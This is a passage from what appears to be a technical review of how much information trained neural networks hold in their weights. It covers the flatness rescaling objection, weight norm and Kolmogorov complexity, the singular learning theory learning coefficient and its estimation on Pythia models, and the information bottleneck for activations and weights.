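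Many real networks use ReLU, the function max(0, z), so they permit the same rescaling. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that, at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, rescaling can make its largest curvature and its trace arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. Measuring flatness by volume instead makes every minimum infinitely flat, because the settings for which w₁w₂ is close to 1 form an endless strip with infinite area. Dinh and colleagues objected to treating flatness as the explanation for good generalisation without specifying how to measure it, but they didn't dispute that the minima found in practice tend to be flatter when the network generalises well.

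They also point out that KL divergence, unlike flatness, is unaffected by a change of variables, which is true if the change applies to both P and Q. But the coding scheme above keeps P fixed. With λ = β = 1, it assigns 1.8 bits to the setting (1, 1) and 75 bits to (10, 0.1). Most of the difference comes from the ‖w*‖² term, because a weight of 10 is very unlikely under N(0,1).

A defender of description length can reply that 75 bits is a wasteful description of a function that also has a short one. On this view, a function's complexity is the description length of the weights that produce it with the fewest bits, and the description length of a given network is only an upper limit. In the example, the balanced weights (1, 1) have the shortest description. In a large network, the weights with the shortest description are much harder to find, and they still depend on P.

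Other replies change the measure of flatness. One multiplies the curvature in each weight by the square of the weight, which in the example gives w₁²w₂² = 1 for both weights, in both settings. Petzka and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, relative flatness, in 2021. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), they found that it had one of the strongest correlations with a small generalisation gap among the measures they compared. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead uses F to define distance between weight settings, so that rescaling does not change sharpness there either.

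Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all weight settings related by such a symmetry as a single point and measures curvature on the resulting space. For a network that fits its training data exactly under squared loss, he proves that the total curvature is at most 2B/η if gradient descent with batch size B and step size η is stable there. Low curvature limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs. With further assumptions, including that the training inputs cover the data distribution well, it also limits the error on new data. However, the curvature depends on how distance is defined on the resulting space. The experiment testing the 2B/η bound used only ten hidden units and 25 examples.

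These repairs have to cover every symmetry of the network. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons can still change measures designed to withstand simpler rescalings. Some symmetries don't depend on ReLU. For example, adding the same numbers to the final-layer weights of every class leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, but *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that doing so can make a sharpness bound calculated from the raw weights grow without limit. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) emphasises that a measure unaffected by all these changes may still fail to predict generalisation.

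The objection applies less to comparisons between ordinary training runs, which don't rescale their weights arbitrarily. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that gradient descent on the full training set drives the largest curvature of the average loss up to about 2 divided by the step size, or 200 for a step size of 0.01. The noise from small batches typically keeps this curvature lower at the same step size. The review presents this as support for the link between flat minima and generalisation, although it also states that naive measures of sharpness depend on how the weights are scaled.

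### Weight norm and program length

The most general notion of a shortest description is Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. No algorithm can calculate it for every output. Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates it to the sum of squared weights, the quantity that weight decay penalises. Suppose that every weight is a multiple of some fixed δ and can't exceed a fixed size. In the version of the preprint dated 19 November 2026, Musat proves that the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can produce a string approaches

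δ² K/log₂ K

as K grows. If this held exactly for a string with a shortest program of a million bits, the network would need about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. In a large network where most weights are zero, the position of each non-zero weight carries information, and specifying one of a million positions takes 20 bits. Listing the positions and values of the non-zero weights turns a network into a program. To turn a program into a network, Musat writes the program as a pattern of non-zero entries in a large matrix and adds a comparatively small circuit that reads and executes it. In Hinton and van Camp's code, by contrast, a weight carries more information if it must be stated more precisely.

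The theorem applies to looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and can in principle carry out any computation. It requires the weights to have fixed precision, because otherwise a single small weight could hold unlimited information in its digits. It also requires that the network's size can vary without penalty. The theorem concerns the smallest possible norm, so rescaling can't affect it, but it doesn't establish that training gets close to this minimum. For a particular trained network, the norm gives only an upper limit on program length.

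Musat shows that, as tasks become more complex, minimising the training loss plus a norm penalty compresses the data about as well as the best program would, with any difference in length becoming negligible relative to the total. This holds only if training reaches the true minimum and the penalty strength matches the complexity of the task.

An earlier version of the preprint concluded that weight decay favours functions in nearly the same way as Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The November version instead reports partial negative results. If the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, then as networks grow, either almost none have a small norm or almost none ever produce any output. Whether some other distribution over weights could match the universal prior remains open.

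## The volume of equally good weights and the learning coefficient

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box roughly measures the volume of equally good weights around the trained ones. A more direct definition measures the volume itself, using a prior P over weight settings. Under this definition, the information in the weights is minus the logarithm of the share of P that falls on settings that do as well as the trained network. If that share is 1/1,024, the weights contain 10 bits.

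*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) connects this definition to description length. Suppose a computer draws random weight settings from P until one fits the training set. The random seed and the number of the successful draw are enough to reconstruct that network. If a share p of settings fits, the search takes 1/p draws on average, so writing down the number takes about −log₂ p bits. If Q is P restricted to the settings that fit, then KL(Q‖P) also equals −log p.

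### Infinitely wide networks

The share is hard to calculate. One old approach is to count symmetries. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent settings, which reduces the information by about 8,500 bits. That is small compared with the 32 million bits taken up by the million 32-bit weights needed to connect two such layers. Bernstein and Yue show that a bound based on these symmetries still grows with the number of weights.

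They instead consider networks with infinitely wide layers, which are easier to analyse. If the weights are random, the network's outputs on the n training inputs follow a joint normal distribution whose correlations depend only on the architecture and the inputs. In a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the network fits the training set if every output has the same sign as its label. The share of weight settings that fit is therefore the probability that n correlated normal variables have the same signs as the labels.

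For example, suppose the outputs for two images have a correlation of 0.5. Both outputs are positive with probability 1/3, while the first is positive and the second negative with probability 1/6. Fitting the labels takes 1.6 bits if the images belong to the same class and 2.6 bits if they don't. With n uncorrelated outputs, it takes n bits. If outputs are perfectly correlated within each class and perfectly opposed between classes, it takes 1 bit, however large n is. Random labels take at least n bits on average with any architecture, because the probabilities of the 2ⁿ possible labellings sum to 1.

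The information is minus the logarithm of this probability. Bernstein and Yue derived an estimator and an upper bound for it, and applied both to MNIST. For a seven-layer architecture, the estimated information was lowest for telling 0 from 1, higher for telling odd digits from even ones, and highest for random labels. However, the information is a property of the architecture and training set, so it is the same for every network that fits the data. Comparing two such networks requires measuring the volume around each one.

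### The volume around a single network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the distribution of the starting weights as the prior. Their region contains the weight settings reachable in a straight line from the trained weights while the average KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones stays below 0.01 nats. They pick random directions u and search along each for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches this limit. For a network with N weights and a uniform prior, the volume is a known constant times the average of r(u)^N. For a Gaussian prior, they replace r(u)^N with an integral along each line.

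Because r is raised to the power of the number of weights, a direction with a 1% larger r counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much in a network with a million weights. The average therefore depends on rare directions with a large r, which random sampling almost never finds. Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often, using the squared gradients that the Adam optimiser records during training, and correct for the uneven sampling. The estimate is still likely to be too low, but it is very unlikely to be far too high, so Scherlis and Belrose trust the larger volume when two versions of the method disagree.

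For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimated the share at about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸). That is 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than storing each weight in 32 bits would take. The bit count is best read as a rough upper limit, because it rises with any volume the search misses and with any weight that training has moved far from its typical starting values.

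The trends are more informative. The volume around Pythia 31M fell throughout training, so the information rose, quickly at first and then more smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with an extra penalty for doing well on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned network fitted the training set but did worse on new images. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but fell below it at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network also began to overfit, and was smaller at the end. This fits the idea that overfit solutions occupy less volume, but the poisoned network also had to learn an additional task, which alone could explain the extra information.

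### Where the Gaussian approximation breaks

Some weights can change without changing the loss at all. In the handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose used for their smallest network, several pixels were always blank, so the weights attached to them could take any value. If we approximate the low-loss region with a Gaussian, its width in a direction with curvature h is proportional to 1/√h. When h = 0, the width is infinite, and so is the volume. A Gaussian prior over the weights keeps the volume finite by making very large weights improbable.

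A weight can affect the loss even where the curvature is zero, and a prior doesn't fix this second problem. If the loss is w⁴, the curvature at w = 0 is zero, but moving the weight to 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.06. If the loss is w₁²w₂², every second derivative at the origin is zero, but the low-loss region is a narrow cross along the two axes. The bell curve has the wrong shape in both cases.

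Such cases are common in neural networks because of degeneracy, the existence of directions in which the weights can change without changing the network's behaviour. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to handle them. The theory asks how fast the volume V(ε) of settings within ε of the minimum loss shrinks as ε shrinks. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient (not the prior's standard deviation, as in the formulas for description length), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The examples below let each weight range from −1 to 1.

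| Loss | Share of settings with loss below ε | Bits at ε = 0.0001 | Bits at ε = 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 6.6 | 10.0 | ½ |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 3.3 | 5.0 | ¼ |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε/4 | 13.6 | 20.3 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ ln 1/ε) | 4.2 | 7.0 | ½, with m = 2 |

Halving the tolerance adds about λ bits, or slightly less in the last row because of the logarithm. When the loss is quadratic in all d weights, λ = d/2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, gave the example of ten weights whose loss is a sum of only eight squares, so λ is 4 instead of 5.

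Curvature affects only the constant c. Changing the loss from w² to 100w² adds 3.3 bits at every small tolerance but leaves λ at ½. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ for the neighbourhood of a particular minimum and proves that smooth, reversible changes of variables don't affect it, which answers the rescaling objection to flatness. In the two-weight network w₂ max(0, w₁x), the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have very different curvatures, but λ is ½ at both because the weights near these settings affect the output only through their product.

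### From volume to description length

With n training examples, differences in average loss much smaller than 1/n are too small to detect, so there is little point in stating the weights more precisely than is needed to keep the loss accurate to about 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n gives a description length of about λ log n. In the classical case this is (d/2) log n, because each of the d weights must be stated to an accuracy of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log n. For a million examples, Murfet's ten weights would take about 100 bits by the classical formula and 80 with λ = 4, ignoring a constant that doesn't depend on n.

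Describing the weights and the data together takes about nL + λ ln n nats, where L is the average loss. More data can therefore justify a more complex solution. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. The first gives the shorter total up to about 43,000 examples, and the second beyond that. Researchers look for such switches during training as signs that a network has acquired new internal structure.

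Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn the argument into a theorem about a two-part code. The sender and receiver share a network architecture and a finite list of distributions the network can produce. Every distribution it can produce is within a KL divergence of ε of one on the list. A listed distribution gets a short codeword if a large volume of weight settings comes close to producing it. The sender transmits the codeword for a listed distribution close to the one that fits the data best, then the data in a code built for the listed distribution.

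Compared with an ideal code designed by someone who knows the true distribution, the extra length is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The code uses a tolerance proportional to 1/n. A finer list would make the codewords longer without shortening the rest of the message much, because even the best-fitting distribution is typically about 1/n away from the truth. A coarser list would add more to the data than it saved on the codeword.

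The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each full context window of text as one example, but say that this doesn't cover later training stages such as reinforcement learning.

They also give a less formal argument about quantisation, which compresses a network by rounding its weights to a grid. If d weights have grid spacing h, each cell of the grid has volume h^d. Setting this equal to the volume of the low-loss region gives a requirement of about

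(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. But a cell can have the right volume and still not fit. Suppose the loss is w₁² and w₂ is free. At ε = 0.0001, the low-loss region is a strip 0.02 wide, while the formula allows square cells with sides of 0.1. An evenly spaced grid can't take full advantage of a free weight, so the formula is too optimistic here.

### Sampling near the trained weights

Mathematicians have worked out λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. For others, Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting the weights wander around their trained values w*. At each step, the sampler moves the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back slightly towards w*, and adds random noise. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics with an added pull. The estimate is

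λ̂ = t × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*),

where t controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. The theory recommends t = n/ln n.

Multiplying by t cancels the effect of curvature. If the loss is aw² and the sampler visits w with probability proportional to exp(−taw²), the average loss is 1/(2t), so the estimate is ½ for any a. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4t) and the estimate is ¼. With a million examples, t is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss would give an estimate of 72.

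Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row and have known learning coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the true value is unknown. Larger step sizes, smaller batches and higher momentum (carrying over more of the previous steps) each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy.

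### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with how well language models withstand compression. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at various points between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For quantisation, they limited the weights to a range from −M to M, rounded them to a grid of evenly spaced values, and chose the M that gave the lowest loss. They then found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5, a threshold near a bend in many of the loss curves.

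The estimated λ and the required number of intervals both tended to rise during training. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line relating the two accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). Other loss limits gave similar curves. The fits were worse when M was the largest weight.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker evidence:

- **Factorisation** replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Models with a higher λ mostly had to keep more of their weights, but for the 6.9-billion-weight model the relationship levelled off late in training.
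- **Noise** in proportion to each weight did more damage when λ was higher, as expected. Noise of the same size for every weight gave a less clear pattern, probably because the weights changed in size during training.
- **Pruning** removed randomly chosen attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), followed by 1,000 steps of retraining. The results were too erratic to compare with λ.

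The correlation for quantisation is striking, but it doesn't confirm the formula. The formula predicts that the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, is linear in λ, but the lines were fitted to the number of intervals itself. The formula also applies only to small increases in loss, and the increase of 0.5 used here is large. Training time could also explain the correlation. In all but the smallest models, λ rose smoothly during training, and plotting compressibility against training steps gave similar curves, so anything else that rose steadily would also have correlated with compressibility.

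### Sampler settings

The estimates depend on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a larger t keeps the sampler closer to the trained weights, which reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier. If t is too small, the sampler can move to a different low-loss region. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network after careful calibration, but 157 ± 57 with settings taken from another network. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, which the true value cannot be.

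Urdshals and colleagues used t = 30 for the Pythia models because they couldn't get stable estimates with the recommended setting. Their estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which they consider unrealistic. An estimate of 100 with t = 30 means that the loss rose by 3.3 on average during sampling. If this is the usual loss per token (a word or part of a word), the sampler mostly visited networks that perform far worse than the compressed ones, so the estimates are hardly local to the trained weights.

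They reply that comparisons between checkpoints of one model can still be meaningful if the settings stay the same, and that the compression results are an independent check. Murfet similarly trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute value, and warns that deep linear networks are, in important ways, less degenerate than ordinary networks. Exact values of the learning coefficient are still scarce. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers models with two weights, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper limits for a class of small networks.

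### Whether the asymptotic theory applies

The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a more basic objection. The theory describes what happens as the amount of data grows while the network stays the same size. For a large network, the amount of data needed for this description to hold could in the worst case grow exponentially with the number of weights. Small changes to the loss can also remove exact degeneracy. If the loss is w⁴ + 0.000001w², the quadratic term makes λ equal to ½, but the volume shrinks as if λ were ¼ until the tolerance approaches 10⁻¹², which corresponds to about a trillion examples.

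The essay gives a more realistic example, in which a network approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones. The matrix's components often decline gradually in importance, with no clear gap between large and small ones. The theory applies if the small components are treated as exactly zero, but it then gives the wrong rate of growth for the description length. The essay argues that the sampling measurements still usefully describe how the loss responds to noise at a given scale, whether or not they equal Watanabe's λ.

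Scherlis and Belrose's results show how much the method can affect estimates of λ. When they varied the KL limit ε for Pythia 31M, the estimated volume shrank roughly as ε^(N/2), which corresponds to a λ of about 15 million. They suggest this is because they used KL divergence instead of the training loss, or because the Gaussian prior limits flat directions. Their sampling may also be responsible, because a random direction u almost always includes some movement along steep directions. This makes r(u) shrink like √ε and r(u)^N like ε^(N/2), even if much of the true volume lies along flat directions that the samples miss.

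### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning, which gives every weight setting a probability based on the prior and the data. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random start and might not favour regions with a large volume. Murfet acknowledges that nobody has closed this gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but points out that λ also describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, which is meaningful however the weights were found.

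*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) partly bridges the gap by showing that Langevin-type noisy gradient descent drifts along the set of minima towards more degenerate regions, and that this drift becomes extremely strong close to them. The result requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and Langevin noise differs from the noise in ordinary training.

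Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doesn't press this objection, because gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Skalse objects instead that a low λ need not mean a simple function, since complicated functions could take up more volume than simple ones in some architectures. Murfet replied that λ measures how hard a function is to represent with a particular architecture, and was never meant to measure Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't depend on the architecture. Skalse expects low λ and low Kolmogorov complexity to go together in real neural networks, but treats this as an assumption added to the theory.

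## The information bottleneck, for activations and for weights

A description length or a learning coefficient measures how much the weights must specify, but not how much of it helps to predict anything. In 1999, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a trade-off between keeping what predicts a target and discarding everything else. If X is an input, Y the target and T a compressed version of X, the best T minimises

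I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β is how many bits about X it is worth storing to gain one bit about Y.

For example, let X be a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and let Y be whether X is even. A full copy of X stores 3 bits, only one of them about Y, and scores 3 − β. Storing only whether X is even scores 1 − β, and storing nothing scores 0. Storing only whether X is even gives the lowest score if β is above 1, and storing nothing gives the lowest score if β is below 1.

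In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this idea to neural networks, with T as the activations of a layer. Each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, so I(X;T) cannot increase from one layer to the next. Researchers later disputed whether I(X;T) also falls within a single layer during training.

### Fitting, then compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities during training. The inputs were the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings, all equally likely, so a layer could hold at most 12 bits about its input. The strings fell into 64 groups, and the chance of a "yes" label depended only on the group, so 6 bits were enough to keep everything relevant to the label. The networks had up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2, and used the activation function tanh, whose outputs lie between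 −1 and 1. The researchers divided this range into 30 equal intervals and calculated the information from the interval that each activation fell in.

Training seemed to have two phases. In a short fitting phase, I(T;Y) rose as the training error fell. In a much longer compression phase, I(X;T) slowly declined. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Early on, the average gradient is large compared with its variation between batches, so the weights move steadily towards lower error. Once the error is small, the variation dominates and the weights move randomly among settings that keep the error small. They argued that this random movement erases irrelevant details of the input, and believed that it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

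### What the intervals measure

A trained network normally has no noise, so the same input always gives the same activations. If no two of the 4,096 strings gave identical activations, the true I(X;T) was 12 bits throughout training, and the decline came from the rounding. With continuous inputs, I(X;T) is infinite for any standard activation function, according to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of networks with rounded activations.

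A single unit shows how rounding can produce both phases. Suppose the unit computes tanh(wx), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the output range is divided into 30 equal intervals, the estimated information is 1.9 bits for w = 0.1, 4.5 bits for w = 1 and 1.2 bits for w = 100. The estimate falls at w = 100 because the large weight pushes nearly every activation into the two outermost intervals, even though tanh(wx) determines x exactly in all three cases. ReLU has no upper limit, so with intervals of the same width the estimate keeps rising, from 2.8 bits at w = 1 to 6.3 bits at w = 100.

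Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found the same contrast in whole networks in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018). Tanh networks showed compression and ReLU networks didn't, although the ReLU networks also generalised well. The tanh networks still compressed under full-batch gradient descent, which has no variation between batches, so noise from that variation wasn't the cause. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the networks did discard information about the rest, but while fitting, not in a later phase. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes another example from Saxe and colleagues, in which two networks had the same information curves, without compression, but generalised very differently.

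Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, kept I(X;T) finite by adding noise to the activations. I(X;T) then falls when training moves the activations for same-class inputs closer together, because the noise makes them harder to tell apart. They concluded that the earlier experiments had been measuring this clustering, and presented evidence that it may not cause good generalisation. On this account, the geometry of the activations does change in the second phase, but the network need not have lost any information.

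Some later studies did find compression without tanh. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used estimators that adapt to the activations. It found that the amount of compression varied with the activation function and the random starting weights, and that only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) estimated information by training other models to decode the activations, and reported compression in convolutional networks with ReLU-type functions. But *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh.

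*Information Bottleneck* provides the cleanest evidence, because rounding is part of the networks it studied and the information can be calculated exactly. Compression occurred in the output layer and, with tanh, in the last hidden layer, but not in hidden layers with ReLU. Networks with many units per layer lost no information, even with coarse rounding.

Papers published in 2025 still disagreed about the compression phase. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) accepts it as a shift from memorisation to abstraction, and compares its timing with that of grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes the compression in tanh networks to randomness introduced by the measurement. Large networks are also hard to measure. *Layer-wise Input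 Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an estimator that was designed for convolutional networks but didn't scale to the widths of standard ones.

### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in language models. They scaled each activation vector to length 1 and assigned it to a set of random directions, with more weight on closer ones. Averaging over 10,000 samples of web text gave a distribution over directions. They measured the information about the token as the entropy of this distribution minus the average entropy of the distributions for individual tokens. In the simplest version, X is the current token and Y is the next one.

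In OLMo2 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the information about the next token rose first. The information about the current token then slowly fell, starting around when the loss levelled off. The 1-billion-weight model completed the first phase but not the second. Across 47 open models, the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, compared with 0.08 for I(T;Y) alone.

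Conklin and colleagues intend their estimates for comparing models, not as true entropies. The soft assignment blurs nearby vectors together, so the estimates may also reflect clustering. The fall in I(X;T) may instead reflect greater use of context. If the activations for "bank" come to depend on whether the text is about rivers or money, the token alone predicts them less well, so the estimate falls even though the model is using more of its input. Consistent with this, the better models had a smaller share of their information about single tokens and a larger share about short phrases. The two phases also appeared when X included up to three preceding tokens, but the models could read up to 512.

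*What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that even the late layers of language models hold very rich information. Residual connections in transformers carry earlier activations forward and tend to inhibit compression. Overall, there is good evidence that activations reorganise during training, but much weaker evidence that they lose information about the input.

### Moving the bottleneck to the weights

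Achille and Soatto applied the bottleneck to the weights instead, through which everything a network learns from its training set must pass. They minimise

E[L_S(W)] + β I(W;S),

where L_S is the loss summed over the training set. A higher β now means more compression, the reverse of the original convention. This is the penalised loss C_β from the discussion of description length, averaged over training sets, with the average distribution of trained weights as P.

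The reason for the penalty comes from splitting the training loss into four terms. Let X and Y be all the inputs and labels in the training set, θ the data source, as before, and p the true distribution of these variables. Then

E[L_S(W)] = H(Y|X,θ) + I(θ;Y|X,W) + E[KL(p(Y|X,W) ‖ p_W(Y|X))] − I(Y;W|X,θ).

- H(Y|X,θ) is the uncertainty about the labels that remains for someone who knows the source.
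- I(θ;Y|X,W) is what the labels reveal about the source that the weights have missed.
- The KL term is the extra loss when the network predicts less well than its weights would allow.
- I(Y;W|X,θ) is the information about the labels that the weights have memorised and that knowledge of the source would not provide.

The split follows from the fact that a cross-entropy is an entropy plus a KL divergence, so the loss is H(Y|X,W) plus the KL term. By definition, I(θ;Y|X,W) = H(Y|X,W) − H(Y|X,W,θ) and I(Y;W|X,θ) = H(Y|X,θ) − H(Y|X,W,θ). Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives the other three terms, H(Y|X,W) = H(Y|X,θ) + I(θ;Y|X,W) − I(Y;W|X,θ).

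Memorisation is the only term with a minus sign, and the other three can't be negative, so training can push the average loss below H(Y|X,θ) only by memorising. Suppose each yes-or-no label has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Someone who knew the rule would still have an average loss of 0.325 nats per label, or 325 nats for 1,000 labels. If a training procedure averages a total loss of 100 nats on these 1,000 labels, the weights must hold at least 225 nats of memorised information about which labels were wrong, which doesn't help on new examples.

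The memorisation term measures memorised label noise, so it doesn't show whether the network found a general rule. If the source determines every label exactly, H(Y|X,θ) is zero and the memorisation term must also be zero, even for a lookup table of the training images.

Ideally, one would cancel the last term by adding it back to the loss, but calculating it requires knowing θ. The term can't exceed I(W;S), so Achille and Soatto penalise I(W;S) instead. This also penalises information about the source. They argue that a suitable β can still separate this information from memorised noise, because the information needed about the source has a fixed limit, while memorising noise takes an amount proportional to the number of examples.

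### Why the transition is at β = 1

Suppose all n labels are random, drawn evenly from C classes. The first term is n ln C and the memorisation term is at most I(W;S), so the average training loss is at least n ln C − I(W;S). Adding the penalty gives

E[L_S(W)] + β I(W;S) ≥ n ln C + (β − 1) I(W;S).

If β is above 1, the right-hand side is smallest when the weights store nothing. If β is below 1, memorising labels can lower the penalised loss. If storing k of the n labels takes exactly k ln C nats, the penalised loss is n ln C − (1 − β) k ln C, which for β below 1 is lowest when k = n. For 10,000 labels in ten classes, the penalised loss is 23,026 nats at any β if the weights store nothing. If they memorise every label, it is 11,513 nats at β = 0.5 and 46,052 at β = 2.

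The argument doesn't depend on the architecture, so the sharp switch seen in the small AlexNet should occur at about the same β in other networks. Achille and Soatto tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, using the AlexNet, an all-convolutional network and a ResNet. All three switched sharply from memorising to not memorising at similar values of β, a little below 1. With true labels, the AlexNet fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1.

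To measure the stored information, they multiplied each weight by random noise whose logarithm had variance α. For P, they used a distribution that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. The KL divergence is then

−½ Σ ln αᵢ + constant,

so reducing one weight's α from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 2.3 nats, enough to store one ten-class label. The constant is arbitrary because the probabilities under P add up to infinity. Only differences between networks are meaningful.

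They then trained the AlexNet on 30,000 images at β = 0.1, varying the share of random labels. The information in the weights rose with this share, and was about 3 nats per image higher for entirely random labels than for true ones. In theory, memorising a random ten-class label takes at least 2.30 nats. If memorising a label takes 3 nats and reduces the loss by 2.3 nats, it lowers the training objective only when β is below about 0.77. This may be why the transition came at β slightly below 1, although the 3 nats come from one architecture at one value of β.

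### From the weights to invariant activations

Achille and Soatto also argue that limiting the information in the weights keeps irrelevant features of new inputs from affecting the activations. They define a nuisance N as anything that affects a single new input X but is independent of its label Y, such as the lighting in a photograph. The activations T are invariant to N if I(T;N) = 0. They are disentangled if the units are statistically independent, in which case the total correlation TC(T), the KL divergence between the units' joint distribution and the product of their individual distributions, is zero.

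The argument assumes that T keeps everything X reveals about the label, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). In that case,

I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y).

This is because T depends on the label and the nuisance only through X, so I(X;T) is at least I(T;N) + I(T;Y|N). Since the nuisance is independent of the label, knowing it can't reduce T's information about the label, so I(T;Y|N) is at least I(T;Y). For example, if photographs carry 3.3 bits about their labels and a layer holds 10 bits about each photograph, at most 6.7 can be about the lighting. Removing the surplus bits therefore makes the layer more invariant to lighting.

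The next premise links the surplus to the weights. Noisy weights produce noisy activations, which carry less information about the input. For a single linear layer whose weights have multiplicative noise α, Achille and Soatto show that I(X;T) + TC(T), divided by the number of units, lies between g(α) and g(α) + c, where

g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)).

The constant c is at most 1, and is small if the layer has many inputs. The function g falls from 2.3 nats at α = 0.01 to 0.23 nats at α = 1. Weights with more noise contain less information, so reducing that information lowers the limit on the sum. Because neither I(X;T) nor TC(T) can be negative, a small sum means both are small, so the layer is nearly invariant and disentangled.

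The final premise is that stochastic gradient descent favours flat minima, where weights tolerate more noise. If so, ordinary training would produce invariance without an explicit penalty. Achille and Soatto suggest that this could also explain the compression phase, but Saxe and colleagues found compression in full-batch training, so batch noise isn't necessary for it.

The one-layer result assumes multiplicative noise, uncorrelated inputs, and activations that approximately follow a bell curve, both overall and for each input. The multilayer version drops TC(T), so it does not cover disentanglement. It limits I(X;T) to g(α) + 1 nats per unit, using whichever earlier layer gives the lowest total. For a layer of 1,000 units, this limit is at least 1,000 nats however noisy the weights are, hundreds of times more than a ten-class label requires. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the multilayer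 bound may be loose. It is too weak to guarantee invariance in a typical deep network, so the evidence for invariance there is experimental.

Their main test covered parts of MNIST digits with ten randomly placed squares and trained classifiers at different values of β. The pattern of squares was the nuisance. To estimate I(T;N), they trained a second network to tell whether a set of activations matched a given pattern. As β rose, the estimate fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. They warn that the estimate is not guaranteed to be good, and that a weak second network could miss information that is present. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, they trained a network to reconstruct the images from activations. At higher β, the reconstructions preserved features such as hair colour and expression but had new backgrounds and hairstyles.

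### Effective information

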